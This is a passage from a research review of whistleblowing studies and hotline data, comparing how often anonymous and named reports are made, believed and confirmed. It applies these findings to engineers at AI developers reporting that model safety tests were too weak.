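Small teams are another obstacle for an AI developer. Suppose 30 people test a model, three of them think the tests were too weak, and software changes each "no" to "yes" with a 20% chance. The company's estimate of the number of doubters will typically be off by 2.6 people, nearly the actual number of doubters. Boudreau and colleagues reduced this error by fixing the number of changes in advance, at two in every ten answers. With six of the 30 answers marked for change, the typical error falls to about 0.8. They acknowledge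 that this protects people less if the answers leak. The company would learn that about three people have doubts, but not which test they doubt or why.

### Working together afterwards

In *Who Gets Stitches?*, Sommerfeldt (2021) asked 227 business students to imagine installing sprinklers in a group of four. One colleague, David, commits misconduct, someone in the group reports him, and the company removes him. The students could then split the remaining 30 hours of work between working with Kevin (the whistleblower), working with John (who saw nothing) and working alone. Some students knew that Kevin had reported David and some did not, as when a report is anonymous. Some also read that the company paid $300 for a report.

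| Hours chosen | With Kevin | With John | Total with colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower known, no reward | 9.3 | 12.3 | 21.6 |
| Whistleblower known, $300 reward | 7.8 | 12.6 | 20.4 |
| Whistleblower unknown, no reward | 10.3 | 10.3 | 20.5 |
| Whistleblower unknown, $300 reward | 10.4 | 10.4 | 20.9 |

Students avoided a known whistleblower, and avoided him more if he had been paid, because they thought he was selfish. Secrecy removed the penalty for taking the reward. This matters because rewards can increase reporting, from 41% to 95% in an experiment by Stikeleather that Sommerfeldt cites.

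Sommerfeldt concludes that secrecy makes people treat all their colleagues as whistleblowers, since students chose about two hours less with John when they didn't know who had reported. The total hours with colleagues suggest a milder reading. Without a reward, students who didn't know the whistleblower chose about one hour less in total than those who did, and with a reward they chose slightly more. Many of them may have had no basis for choosing, since 58% gave ten hours to each option, compared with 30% of those who knew.

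Sommerfeldt recognized this problem and ran a second experiment with 156 accounting students and a larger group of imaginary colleagues. This time the students picked three people for the next job, either from their five remaining colleagues or from outside the group. Students who knew who the whistleblower was picked 2.4 current colleagues on average, and those who didn't picked 1.7. This is better evidence of a downside to anonymity, although the colleagues were still imaginary.

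Sommerfeldt suggests that companies that depend heavily on cooperation might do better to disclose the whistleblower's name. This seems like bad advice for safety concerns. Curtis and Taylor's auditors were least willing to report when their names would be disclosed, and a safety lead should not want cooperation that depends on nobody raising problems. In the first experiment, students who didn't know who the whistleblower was agreed more strongly that it was normal for employees to report misconduct. Sommerfeldt treats this as a reason for wariness among colleagues, but many safety leads would welcome it.

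### From fraud to safety tests

None of these experiments covered reports of a weak safety test. Curtis and Taylor come closest, because they included a breach of auditing standards, the rules for carrying out an audit. Auditors were more likely to report that than a breach of their professional code. This is mildly encouraging for technical concerns, although an auditor can cite a written standard, which makes the case easier to argue than an engineer's claim that test conversations were too short.

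The participants also differ from AI engineers. Sommerfeldt's first group had an average age under 20, and even evening MBA students with jobs don't risk losing those jobs by filling in a questionnaire. Garment workers had much more to fear, perhaps more than an engineer who could easily find another job. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos's study of unemployment benefits suggests that people become more willing to complain about safety when losing their job would hurt them less.

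Two patterns in the review by Nicholls and colleagues probably apply to engineers. All 14 studies that examined seriousness found that people are more willing to report wrongdoing when it is more serious, and all five that examined job roles found that people are more willing when reporting is part of their job. Someone whose job is to find faults in a model may feel able to criticize a test under their own name. If so, anonymity would be more useful to people outside the safety team, and to a tester whose objection would delay a launch their manager has already promised.

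The experiments may also exaggerate anonymity's effect because a student reading about an anonymous hotline can assume that nobody will trace the call. Someone reporting a problem with a model test can't assume this if only five people know which version of the model was tested.

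## Experiments on whether anonymous reports are believed

Extra reports help only if the people who receive them take them seriously. To test whether anonymity makes them less likely to do so, researchers have shown auditors and investigators an invented report, with or without the sender's name, and asked how credible it seems and what they would do about it.

### The retracted study

*Effects of Anonymous Whistle‐Blowing and Perceived Reputation Threats* (Hunton and Rose, 2011) is the usual source for the claim that companies ignore anonymous reports. It describes an experiment in which 83 audit committee members supposedly judged a report that executives had committed accounting fraud. The journal retracted the paper in 2015, so its results are not evidence.

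Retraction Watch's *Former accounting prof adds his 32nd retraction* reprints the journal's retraction notice. James Hunton's university, Bentley, had found compelling evidence that he fabricated data in two other studies without his co-authors' knowledge. He had also generated the data for the retracted study, and he did not show that they were valid when asked. His co-author, Jacob Rose, says that in July 2014 he asked journals to retract every joint paper for which Hunton had collected the data.

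The notice says only that nobody can confirm these data, not that Hunton invented them. The paper's conclusion could still be right, but the experiment is not evidence for it.

By then the claim had circulated for five years, helped by press releases such as the University of New Hampshire's *Anonymous Whistle-Blowing Systems Are Often Dysfunctional, New Research Finds* (2010). Statements that boards dismiss anonymous tips may go back to this paper, so their source is worth checking.

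Hunton is not an author of any of the studies below. One of them is indirectly linked to the retracted paper, because Rose is a co-author and the scenario is adapted from that paper. But the experiment came from another researcher's doctoral work, and adapting the scenario did not involve using the doubtful data.

### Doubting a report but investigating it anyway

That study is *Chief Audit Executives' Evaluations of Whistle-Blowing Allegations* (Guthrie, Norman and Rose, 2012). The participants were chief audit executives, who run companies' internal audit departments, and their deputies. They are a good group to test because chief audit executives were responsible for following up anonymous allegations at 71% of companies in a survey cited in *The Effects of Reputation Threat and Whistle-Blowing Report Source* (Guthrie, 2008), an earlier summary of the experiment.

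Each participant read one report of accounting fraud, either anonymous or named. In the report, the wrongdoers had either exploited serious weaknesses in the company's internal controls (the checks meant to prevent fraud and error) or found a way around the controls. Exploited weaknesses reflect worse on the internal audit department, which had already evaluated the controls.

Guthrie's summary lists 94 participants, half of them deputies, with an average of 13 years in internal audit, but the published article lists 79. In both versions, participants found the anonymous report significantly less credible than the named one.

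Yet Guthrie found no significant difference in the resources they set aside to investigate it. Their comments and answers to follow-up questions suggest that they deliberately ignored their doubts and meant to investigate fully. Several said they would get as much money as they needed from the audit committee.

This is encouraging, but it is easier to spend imaginary money than real money, and experienced auditors know they are supposed to investigate. Each participant saw only one version, so they couldn't compare the two reports and adjust their answers to look fair.

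Belief also depended on the kind of wrongdoing, with participants giving less credence to reports that someone had exploited weak controls. They felt more responsible about these reports but didn't say they felt a greater threat to their reputation. According to the published article, they also allocated more resources to these reports despite believing them less, whereas the earlier summary reported no significant difference in resources.

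An AI developer has the same problem if a report that a test was too weak goes to the safety lead who approved the test. The lead may doubt the report whether or not anyone signed it. The company can reduce this risk by having someone else judge the report.

### When doubt reduces follow-up

Kaplan, Pope and colleagues (2020), in *External Investigators' Follow-Up Intentions When Whistleblowers Report Healthcare Fraud*, asked highly experienced health-care investigators to imagine working for an insurer and to review a caller's report that a medical provider was committing billing fraud. The investigators found the report less credible when it was anonymous and were less inclined to follow it up.

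Perceived credibility "fully mediated" the difference in intentions to follow up. That is, anonymity lowered credibility, lower credibility went with weaker intentions, and no significant link between anonymity and intentions remained once credibility was taken into account. If that is right, these investigators were less inclined to pursue anonymous reports because they believed them less, and not also because a report is more trouble to check when its author can't be questioned. However, the same people rated credibility and follow-up after reading the same report. Someone who didn't want to pursue the case might have rated the report less credible to justify that, and the statistics would look much the same.

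In some versions, the caller had already confronted the wrongdoer, but this made no significant difference to credibility or follow-up. That is weak evidence against Near and Miceli's explanation that receivers distrust people who are unwilling to face the accused.

### Whether a reply closes the gap

An anonymous report might be more believable if the reporter answers questions through a two-way channel. Young tested this in a dissertation, *The design and evaluation of an anonymous, two-way, ethics management reporting system* (2015). The 301 participants came from professional associations for accountants, internal auditors, fraud examiners and compliance officers. They read messages between an investigator and an employee of a fictional glass-coating company. The employee reported that the chief executive wanted to backdate invoices so that about $2 million of the next year's sales would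 count towards the year just ended.

The employee was either anonymous or named. After the employee's first message, the investigator always asked for more information. What the employee did next differed across five versions. Participants then rated the report's credibility from 0 to 100.

| What the employee did | Anonymous | Named | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent full information, then never replied | 72.7 | 78.3 | 5.6 |
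| Sent full information, then replied with nothing new | 78.5 | 77.5 | −1.0 |
| Sent half the information, then the rest when asked | 73.8 | 81.0 | 7.2 |
| Sent half the information, then replied with nothing new | 71.9 | 76.9 | 5.0 |
| Sent half the information, then never replied | 64.7 | 80.5 | 15.9 |

Averaged over the five versions, the anonymous employee scored 72.3 and the named one 78.8, a gap of 6.5 points. (Young's text gives a gap of more than 32 percentage points, but that is the sum of the five gaps.) Participants were also about five points less confident in their ratings of anonymous reports.

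The gap between named and anonymous reports was widest when the employee sent half the information and then ignored the investigator's question. The named employee was not believed any less for doing this. The gap averaged 10.7 points across the two versions in which the employee never replied, and 3.7 points across the three in which the employee did.

In the published version, *The impact of anonymous, two-way, computer-mediated communication on perceived whistleblower credibility*, Young, Courtney and colleagues (2020) report that anonymous whistleblowers were seen as less credible than named ones when communication was one-way, but that the difference was not statistically significant when it was two-way. The dissertation goes further and concludes that anonymous whistleblowers who use two-way communication can be seen as equally credible.

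That conclusion doesn't follow, because the sample is small enough to miss a real gap, as in Curtis and Taylor's survey of auditors. In Young's main test, anonymous employees who supplied the missing half when asked scored 5.6 points lower than named employees who sent only one message. That is nearly as large as the overall gap of 6.5 points, and it wasn't significant mainly because the test compared only 34 participants with 59.

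The 95% confidence interval, the range of true gaps reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 12.6 points in the named employee's favor to 1.3 points in the anonymous employee's favor. That range includes no gap, but it also includes a gap nearly twice the size of the overall one.

To show that two groups are equal for practical purposes, researchers have to decide beforehand the largest gap that wouldn't matter, then rule out anything larger. With ratings as scattered as Young's, ruling out a gap of more than 5 points would take roughly 180 people in each group, even if the true gap were zero.

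A better test of two-way messaging is whether the gap shrinks when the employee replies. By a rough calculation from the published averages, the gap was 7 points smaller when the employee replied, with an interval from about 15 points smaller to 1 point larger. Replying probably helps an anonymous reporter, but the experiment was too small to confirm this or to show how much it helps.

The versions without a reply also poorly represent a real one-way channel, such as an unsigned letter, where nobody expects an answer to follow-up questions. Participants saw the investigator ask a question and get no answer, and they may have held the silence against the employee. In effect, Young compared reporters who come back to a two-way channel with reporters who don't. An AI developer that installs such a channel would have both kinds. Those who never log in again leave questions unanswered and may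 also lose some credibility.

A report that people believe may also be of little use to an investigator. An anonymous employee who sent half the information and then politely declined to say more scored 71.9, almost as much as one who supplied the other half. Only about 30 people rated each version, so the similarity could be due to chance. If the similarity is real, people believe an employee who politely refuses to say more nearly as much as one who supplies the missing facts, even though the refusal gives the investigator nothing new to check.

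The participants only read the exchange, so they never asked any questions. Young suggests having real people play both parts. That would be a much better experiment for technical dissent, because so much depends on whether the investigator asks the right question and understands the answer.

### Similar budgets

Young's participants also divided a monthly budget of $100,000 between investigating the report and starting a new compliance program. On average they gave $60,400 to investigating anonymous reports and $60,900 to investigating named ones. This null result is more informative than the one for credibility, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from about $6,900 less for anonymous reports to about $6,000 more. Anonymity is therefore unlikely to cut the investigation budget by much more than a tenth.

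The setup may have hidden a difference, though. The instructions said that an investigation costs about $50,000, which probably pulled everyone's answers towards that figure. Young also points out that participants may have thought this allegation deserved a full investigation whatever they thought of its source. Or they may have believed the anonymous report less but expected it to cost more to check, so the two effects canceled out. In that case, equal budgets would buy a less thorough investigation of the anonymous report.

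Young proposed a two-way reporting system in the same dissertation, and the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, helped fund the published study. Both had some interest in a favorable result. The finding agrees with Guthrie's, at least on budgets.

The health-care investigators' weaker intentions may not contradict these two results. Suppose a safety lead investigates any report that seems at least 50% credible. A report that would seem 79% credible with a name and 72% without one gets investigated either way. A report that would seem 54% credible with a name drops to about 47% without one, so it isn't investigated. An allegation that a chief executive asked for backdated invoices is probably credible enough to be investigated with or without a name. An engineer's worry that test conversations were too short could easily fall below the threshold if it were anonymous, so similar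 budgets for grave fraud allegations are weak evidence that anonymous technical concerns would be investigated too.

Still, these experiments suggest that the invented example in the first section set take-up of anonymous reports too low, at 50%. If take-up fell only in proportion to Young's credibility ratings, it would drop from 80% for named reports to about 73% for anonymous ones. The company that accepts only anonymous reports would then resolve nearly 15 concerns instead of 10, more than the 12 it would resolve with named reports. If take-up, like the budgets, didn't fall at all, the company would resolve 16.

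These figures are rough, because rating a report's credibility is different from deciding whether to investigate it. Still, based on them, disbelief seems to be a smaller obstacle than the difficulty of resolving an anonymous report once someone has started investigating it.

### Trying to work out who wrote it

A receiver may also respond to an anonymous report by trying to identify its author. Rains and Scott (2022) tested a theory of this behavior called the receiver response model. In the model, people who get a message from an unidentified source judge how anonymous the source is, how much they want to know who it is, and whether they could find out.

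Participants in the experiment had less desire to identify the source, and felt less able to, when the message came through mass communication than when it was interpersonal. Those who wanted to identify the source, or felt able to, were more likely to intend to try. The more anonymous a source seemed, the more people wanted to identify it and the less able they felt. These last links are correlations, so they don't show that making a source more anonymous makes people want to identify it more.

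A report to a safety lead about one test of one model is much more like a personal message than a broadcast. If only five people knew which version the team tested, the lead has a reason to wonder who wrote the report and a fair chance of guessing. The reason may be innocent, since the engineer who wrote the report could explain what it leaves out. But a wrong guess could expose someone else to retaliation, and it could also distort the lead's judgment of the report, for example if the lead attributes it to a colleague who complains about everything.

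A two-way channel might reduce the temptation to guess who wrote the report, because the lead could ask questions without knowing whom they were asking. Rains and Scott's experiment didn't test that. A simpler precaution is to give the report first to someone who doesn't know the team and would find it harder to guess.

### Reasonable and unreasonable doubt

These experiments don't show that receivers are wrong to believe anonymous reports less, because the allegations were invented and the ratings couldn't be checked against the truth. The participants may have been prejudiced against anonymous reports, or they may have learned from experience that such reports are less often correct.

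Discounting a report because it is anonymous is unreasonable if a named report with the same content would be no more likely to be true. But the receiver can often learn from a name what the author was in a position to see, whether they know the subject, and whether they have a quarrel with the person they accuse. Signing a report can also be a sign of confidence if people who are unsure are more afraid to give their names.

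In the second section's invented case, switching to anonymous reports lowered the chance that a report was correct from 60% to 43%, so an unprejudiced receiver should have lowered their belief by the same 17 points. Young's participants rated anonymous reports 6.5 points lower for credibility. Credibility ratings aren't probabilities, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a drop of this size needn't come from prejudice.

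Participants' response to thin reports is harder to defend. When the employee never replied, halving the information lowered the anonymous reporter's score by 8 points and left the named reporter's unchanged. This difference also falls short of statistical significance, so it could be chance. If it is real, participants may have reasoned that an investigator can always ask a named employee for the rest. That would make the named report easier to settle, but until the investigator asks, it is a poor reason to think the report more likely to be true.

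The term "credibility" makes it easy to mix up those two judgments. A safety lead could instead record separately how likely a report is to be right and how hard it would be to check. If a report is hard to check, the safety lead has a reason to send questions through the channel or look for evidence elsewhere, but shouldn't rate the report as less likely to be right.

A column in Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, recommends giving anonymous reports "serious, proportionate attention" rather than dismissing them or accepting them as a verdict. This is sensible but doesn't specify what the attention should be proportionate to. The possible harm and the effort a first check takes are probably better guides than whether the report is signed. In the second section's example, checking the test log for half a day was worthwhile for any report with more than a 1.25% chance of being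 correct, and no discount in these experiments is nearly large enough to put a plausible report below that threshold.

The participants in these experiments also judged only one allegation. At a real company, a second report about the same test may arrive, and it should change the receiver's belief considerably. In the invented case, one anonymous report tripled the odds that a concern was correct, to 0.75. A second, independent report about the same problem would triple them again, to 2.25, raising the chance that the concern was correct from 43% to 69%.

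But the receiver needs to know that the second report is independent. With named reports, a safety lead can see that two people wrote them and ask whether they talked to each other. Two anonymous reports may come from one engineer who wrote twice, or from two who heard the same rumor. In either case, the chance should stay close to 43%. A two-way channel lets the lead ask each author how they learned of the problem, although someone pretending to be two people could lie. The reports are more convincing if they contain different details that the lead can check, such as a test log entry in one and a decision recorded in meeting minutes in the other.

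All the allegations in these experiments concerned fraud, and the people judging them mostly worked in accounting, compliance or fraud investigation. A safety lead at an AI developer has an advantage over these judges because the lead can often assess a technical argument directly. If a report explains why longer conversations might bring out the behavior, the lead can judge the explanation without knowing who wrote it.

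If the report contains only the claim that the conversations were too short, the author's identity matters a great deal. The lead would reasonably give more weight to an engineer who has run such tests for years than to someone who has never run one, but can't tell which of them wrote an anonymous report. The engineer can partly make up for this by giving reasons, for example that an earlier model began to misbehave only after 40 exchanges. But if only a few people saw that happen, the lead may be able to infer from that detail who wrote the report.

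## Company hotline records: how often anonymous reports are confirmed

Unlike those experiments, companies' hotline records contain real reports and investigators' conclusions. In the largest collection, the typical organization confirms about a third of its anonymous reports and half of its named ones. But anonymous reporters tend to raise different subjects and use different channels than named reporters, so anonymity probably causes only part of the gap.

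### The largest collection

NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 of its customers received in 2025, excluding customers that received fewer than ten. NAVEX sells hotlines and software for tracking reports, so it has a commercial interest in showing that hotlines work.

At the median organization, 55% of reports were anonymous. Investigators substantiated 34% of the anonymous reports and 50% of the named ones. The gap has been between 14 and 17 percentage points every year since 2022. The follow-up rate, the share of anonymous reporters who came back to the system, was 31%.

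NAVEX counts a report as named if the reporter gave a name, even if the company then treated the report as confidential. Its figures therefore can't show whether confidential reports are confirmed more or less often than open ones.

Each of these figures is the median of the rates NAVEX calculates for individual organizations, which can differ greatly from the rate for all reports pooled. Suppose one company receives 1,000 reports, 20% of them anonymous, and two small companies receive 20 reports each, with 60% anonymous at one and 70% at the other. The median rate is 60%, but only 22% of all the reports (226 of 1,040) are anonymous.

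Something similar happens in the real data. Weighting NAVEX's figures for each subject by the number of reports gives a pooled anonymous share of roughly 28%, about half the median. So most reports at a typical organization are anonymous, even though most reports in the database as a whole are not. One reason for the lower pooled share is that 41% of the reports arrived through neither the phone hotline nor the website. Many of these began as a conversation with a manager, and hardly any are anonymous. Safecall (2026), another hotline vendor, reports that 56% of its own cases are anonymous.

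Medians reduce the influence of a few huge companies, but they are imprecise when companies are small. An organization that reached a conclusion on six anonymous reports can have a substantiation rate of 33% or 50%, but nothing in between. Some of NAVEX's customers received only ten reports in the whole year, so the 16-point gap is less precise than one might expect from 2.37 million reports.

The follow-up rate rose from 26% in 2024 to 31% in 2025. NAVEX also noticed a slight rise in the substantiation of anonymous reports, which it had hoped to see as more reporters returned. The increase in follow-up is too small to test whether returning reporters raise the substantiation rate. If returning raised a report's chance of substantiation by 20 percentage points, five more returning reporters in every 100 would add only one point to the overall rate, which rounding could hide.

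### Safety reports

NAVEX also gives pooled figures for 24 subjects. The table shows the four most relevant to safety, with three others for comparison.

| Subject | Share of all reports | Anonymous | Substantiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imminent threat to people, animals or property | 0.4% | 7% | 83% |
| Product quality and safety | 0.7% | 18% | 69% |
| Environment | 0.2% | 26% | 67% |
| Workplace health and safety | 6.6% | 30% | 64% |
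| Accounting, auditing and financial reporting | 2.3% | 29% | 46% |
| Discrimination | 5.6% | 40% | 32% |
| Retaliation | 1.2% | 31% | 16% |

Investigators confirmed most of the safety reports, probably because they can inspect a blocked fire exit or a leaking tank. Discrimination and retaliation claims usually depend on a manager's motives, which are harder to establish. The 16% confirmation rate for retaliation reports is also discouraging for anyone deciding whether to sign a report, since an employee who is punished for signing will probably struggle to prove it.

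The product quality and safety category is the closest match to a concern about an AI model. It includes claims that a product is unsafe for its intended use or falls short of industry standards. It makes up under 1% of all reports, or about 16,000, nearly 3,000 of them anonymous. An engineer's report that a team tested the wrong model version would fit here, and investigators could check it about as easily as a report of a faulty part. A report that the test conversations were too short would also fit, but the 69% is weak evidence of whether investigators would confirm it, because most product complaints probably concern something an inspector can measure.

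The confirmation rates for single subjects also change more than the quality of reports plausibly could. The rate for product quality and safety was 46% in 2022, and the rate for accounting fell from 61% to 46% in one year. Changes in NAVEX's customers, or in how they classify reports, may explain much of the variation.

NAVEX doesn't separate anonymous from named reports when it gives outcomes for each subject. Product-safety reports are confirmed at a high rate, but 82% of them are named, so the anonymous ones could be confirmed just as often as the named ones or much less often.

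### Reports that drop out of the rate

NAVEX calculates the substantiation rate by dividing the number of reports that investigators found correct by the number they found either correct or incorrect. It leaves out reports that a company closed for "insufficient information", which are the ones whose investigation anonymity is most likely to hinder. If an investigator asks an anonymous engineer which test run they mean, gets no answer and closes the case for lack of information, the substantiation rate doesn't change.

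To see how much this could matter, suppose a company receives 100 anonymous and 100 named reports, and closes 25 of the anonymous ones and 5 of the named ones for lack of information. Suppose also that NAVEX's rates apply to the remaining 75 anonymous and 95 named reports.

| | Anonymous | Named |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 100 | 100 |
| Closed for insufficient information | 25 | 5 |
| Reports with a verdict | 75 | 95 |
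| Substantiation rate among those | 34% | 50% |
| Confirmed reports | 25.5 | 47.5 |
| Share of all reports confirmed | 25.5% | 47.5% |

The gap grows from 16 to 22 points. A named report is now nearly twice as likely to be confirmed as an anonymous one, instead of about one and a half times.

Some companies also close reports before anyone has investigated them. NAVEX warns that customers often mark a case as closed on the day it arrives because they have passed it to another department, which may still be investigating. In 2025, customers closed 15% to 25% of cases on the day they arrived, depending on the category. Others never investigate properly. *The Difficulty of Being Good* (Soltes, 2018) quotes a forensic audit manager at the security company ADT, where more than seven hotline calls over two years pointed to the same theft. Nobody followed them up properly, and the scheme cost the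 company more than $100,000. The manager thought investigating the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000.

Official figures are also unclear about which reports the confirmation rate covers. Australia's corporate regulator, ASIC (2025), surveyed 134 companies that had received 8,095 disclosures in the year to June 2025. On average, over half of the disclosures that qualified for legal protection were anonymous. The average substantiation rate was 24%, but in the summary this is a share of the qualifying disclosures that companies investigated, while in the main text it is a share of all qualifying disclosures. If companies investigated 80 of every 100 qualifying disclosures, they confirmed about 19 by the first definition and 24 by the second.

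ASIC's 24% isn't directly comparable with NAVEX's overall median of 44%, so the difference doesn't show that Australian companies receive worse reports. ASIC counted only disclosures that qualified for protection, which were 39% of the total, and averaged across companies instead of taking the median. Its figure also combines anonymous and named disclosures, so it can't be used to test the gap between the two in NAVEX's data.

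An AI developer that wanted to know how anonymity affects its own reports would need to count how many it received, investigated, closed for lack of information and confirmed, with separate totals for anonymous and named reports. It should also count the concerns it settled without finding a fault, which appear as failures in a substantiation rate.

### How many new reports make up for displaced ones

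The invented company in the first section needed 1.4 new reports for every named report that became anonymous. NAVEX's rates allow a similar calculation with real data, although it counts confirmed reports instead of resolved concerns:

**new reports needed per displaced report = (named rate − anonymous rate) ÷ anonymous rate**

Suppose a company opens an anonymous channel and 100 people who would have given their names switch to it. At NAVEX's rates, the company would have confirmed 50 of their reports if they had given their names, but now confirms 34. To make up the missing 16, it needs 47 new anonymous reports, since 34% of 47 is 16. It therefore breaks even at 0.47 new reports for each person who switched.

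With the lower shares from the invented case, 25.5% and 47.5%, each displaced report is 22 percentage points less likely to be confirmed, and the break-even point rises to 0.86. It reaches 1 if the company closes 30% of anonymous reports for lack of information instead of 25%.

Even at break-even, the company has more work. At a ratio of 0.47, it has to handle 147 reports to confirm the same 50 cases it would have found among 100, so a company with two investigators might reasonably want a better ratio.

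The calculation also attributes the whole gap to anonymity, as if leaving out a name cut a report's chance of confirmation from 50% to 34%. If leaving out the name lowers the chance by only 5 percentage points, and the rest of the gap comes from differences in what people report, the company needs 0.15 new reports per displaced one (5 ÷ 34).

The people the channel attracts may also be right more or less often than those who already report anonymously. If the company confirms only 20% of their reports, the break-even point is 0.8 (16 ÷ 20), even if it closes no reports for lack of information.

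Hotline records can't show how many anonymous reports would have been made under a name if there were no anonymous channel. A company could estimate this roughly by comparing the number of named reports before and after it opens the channel, or by opening it at some sites first and comparing them with the rest.

### Different subjects and different channels

Anonymous and named reporters tend to raise different subjects. About 43% of reports about rudeness and other incivility at work were anonymous, compared with 8% of those about data privacy. Investigators confirmed 48% of the incivility reports and 74% of the data-privacy reports. Many data-privacy reports are probably routine notices of a lost laptop or a misdirected file, which are easy to confirm and which employees have little reason to send anonymously.

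Differences in subject account for roughly 5 points of the gap, according to an estimate based on NAVEX's tables. If investigators confirmed anonymous and named reports equally often within each of the 24 subjects, they would still confirm about 49% of anonymous reports and 54% of named ones, because the two groups have a different mix of subjects.

This estimate uses pooled figures, while the 16-point gap comes from medians, so the two are only roughly comparable. The estimate may also be too low, because two catch-all subjects, "other human resources" and "other business integrity", contain about half of all reports, and anonymous and named reporters may write about different things within each.

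The channel may matter more. The shares of reports in this table are pooled, and the other two columns are medians.

| Channel | Share of all reports | Anonymous | Substantiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone hotline | 25% | 50% | 33% |
| Website | 34% | 71% | 39% |
| Other, such as email or a talk with a manager | 41% | 3% | 60% |

Even if anonymity made no difference within each channel, these figures imply that investigators would confirm about 38% of anonymous reports and 51% of named ones. That 13-point difference is most of the 16-point gap. It arises because nearly all anonymous reports come through the hotline or the website, where companies confirm a smaller share of every kind of report, while most named reports in this calculation come through the other channels.

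Anonymity may still affect how often reports are confirmed. In-person reports may be confirmed more often partly because the reporter is there to answer questions, which is also a benefit of giving a name. Managers may also record only the conversations that sound serious, which would keep weak complaints out of the records. The calculation shows only how much of the gap could come from the channel.

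Comparing phone and web reports is more useful because people can use either channel without giving a name. Web reports are anonymous much more often, yet investigators confirm a larger share of them. People may explain themselves better in writing, or the website may attract more office workers, who have easier access to documents.

At an AI developer, engineers probably raise most doubts about tests in review meetings and messages to colleagues, where nobody logs them as reports. The few that reach a hotline will be unusual, perhaps because a manager has already dismissed them. A low confirmation rate for hotline reports would therefore be weak evidence of what happens when engineers raise ordinary technical concerns anonymously.

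### What the reporter knows

Reporters also differ in how they learned of the problem. *Are Secondhand Internal Whistleblowing Reports Credible?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) describes a study by the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch of more than two million reports to NAVEX's customers between 2004 and 2017. In the study, managers were 47.7% more likely to substantiate a secondhand report than a firsthand one.

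Stubben and Welch suggest that people complain about small slights to themselves but rarely bother to report those done to others. People with firsthand knowledge of serious wrongdoing may also keep quiet because they took part in it. Subject also plays a role, since Radical Compliance's *Study* (2019) notes that secondhand reports are disproportionately about accounting and business integrity.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Harvard Business Review's *Leaders Find Hearsay More Credible Than Firsthand Reports* (2025) seems to describe the same reports but says secondhand ones are "nearly twice as likely" to be substantiated. If managers confirm 40% of firsthand reports, they would confirm 59% of secondhand ones by the earlier figure and nearly 80% by the later one.

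Even the smaller effect could produce a gap between anonymous and named reports. Suppose half of named reports are secondhand but only a quarter of anonymous ones are. If managers confirmed 59% of secondhand reports and 40% of firsthand ones, they would confirm about 50% of named reports and 45% of anonymous ones, even if anonymity itself made no difference. If anonymous reports were instead more often secondhand, the published gap would understate how much anonymity reduces confirmation. This is plausible, because people who complain about their own treatment usually give away who they are.

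Managers' beliefs may also affect substantiation rates, because these rates record what managers concluded, which isn't always the truth. Stubben, Burris and colleagues (2024), in *Not just hearsay and rumor*, ran experiments to explain the pattern and found that managers suspect firsthand reporters of acting in their own interest. If managers also trust anonymous reporters less, as Young and colleagues found for one-way messages, they may confirm fewer correct anonymous reports.

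Whether a company confirms a report from an outsider, such as a supplier or customer, can depend on how much that person knows. At the median NAVEX customer, 45% of outsiders' reports were anonymous, compared with 58% of employees' reports. Yet companies confirmed about a third of outsiders' reports and more than four in ten of employees', probably because outsiders see less of what happened.

Reporting a safety concern secondhand may be a good way to stay anonymous. If only five people saw which model version went into the test, but thirty heard about it over lunch, one of the thirty can report it with much less risk of being identified, and an investigator can still easily check the report against the test log. But someone who only heard that the test conversations were too short probably can't explain why that matters, even if an investigator manages to reach them.

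### Trust in the employer

People who don't trust their employer have more reason to stay anonymous. NAVEX's *Regional Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report* (2026) treats a lower rate of anonymous reporting as a sign of better trust in the reporting system. ASIC's figures fit this, with a median of 0.75 disclosures per 100 employees at companies where no more than a quarter of the qualifying disclosures were anonymous, compared with 0.49 where more than three quarters were. But the comparison covers only 43 companies, and other differences, such as industry, could explain the gap.

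Distrust can make reports harder to confirm even when the reporter gives a name. If a manager has frightened a whole team, the person who reports is more likely to do so anonymously, and the colleagues who could back them up are more likely to say they saw nothing. Companies that employees distrust may also investigate badly or prefer not to find anything. In a pooled comparison, many of the anonymous reports would come from such companies and teams, so the effect of distrust would look like an effect of anonymity.

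NAVEX's medians avoid part of this problem. Most organizations probably count once in the anonymous median and once in the named one, so a badly run company lowers both. A company-wide figure still can't correct for differences between teams in the same company.

NAVEX sometimes overstates how much anonymity explains differences between organizations. It suggests that private companies may substantiate more reports than public ones because fewer of their reports are anonymous (52%, compared with 55%). But with a 16-point gap between the substantiation rates of named and anonymous reports, a 3-point difference in the anonymous share would change the overall rate by only about half a point.

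The most useful comparison would be between anonymous and named reports on the same subject, made through the same channel in the same company, including those closed for lack of information. That comparison still wouldn't remove differences in how much the reporters know. A company could get closer by having someone remove the names from a random half of its named reports before investigators see them, then comparing how often each half is confirmed. It would need to exclude urgent cases and let investigators question the reporters in the other half as usual.

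### Whether the reports do any good

A hotline with a low confirmation rate can still be useful, because a few confirmed reports may prevent a great deal of harm. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, studied nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 listed US companies. Companies with more reports later faced fewer government fines and serious lawsuits, and those they did face were smaller.

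Reports may let managers fix problems before a regulator or a court hears of them. But well-run companies may also break fewer rules and encourage people to speak up, which would produce the same pattern even if nobody acted on the reports. Stubben and Welch accounted for other differences between companies, but a company's culture is hard to measure. Their result also covers the total number of reports, anonymous or not, so it doesn't show that anonymous ones help.

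Only 0.7% of the reports concerned accounting, the subject for which Congress required these channels, while 8.1% concerned workplace safety. Employees evidently use hotlines to report whatever worries them. A publicly traded AI developer that set up a hotline for accounting complaints should expect some reports about its models, and should decide in advance who is qualified to assess them.

Johansson and Carey (2016), in *Detecting Fraud*, asked whether anonymous channels help companies detect fraud, mostly theft and other misuse of assets. Soltes lists their paper among several with evidence that reporting systems can help. He also cites figures from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, in which frauds exposed by a tip had lasted a median of 17 months, compared with 24 months for those found by external auditors. Not all of these tips were anonymous, though, and the kinds of fraud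 that colleagues notice may be easier to catch early.

Investigators can also often check reports of theft without the reporter's help, and NAVEX's customers confirmed 74% of reports about misused assets. An anonymous report that someone had deleted unfavorable test results might be confirmed as often, since a developer can check its backups. The evidence on theft applies much less to technical dissent.

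### Testing hotlines from outside

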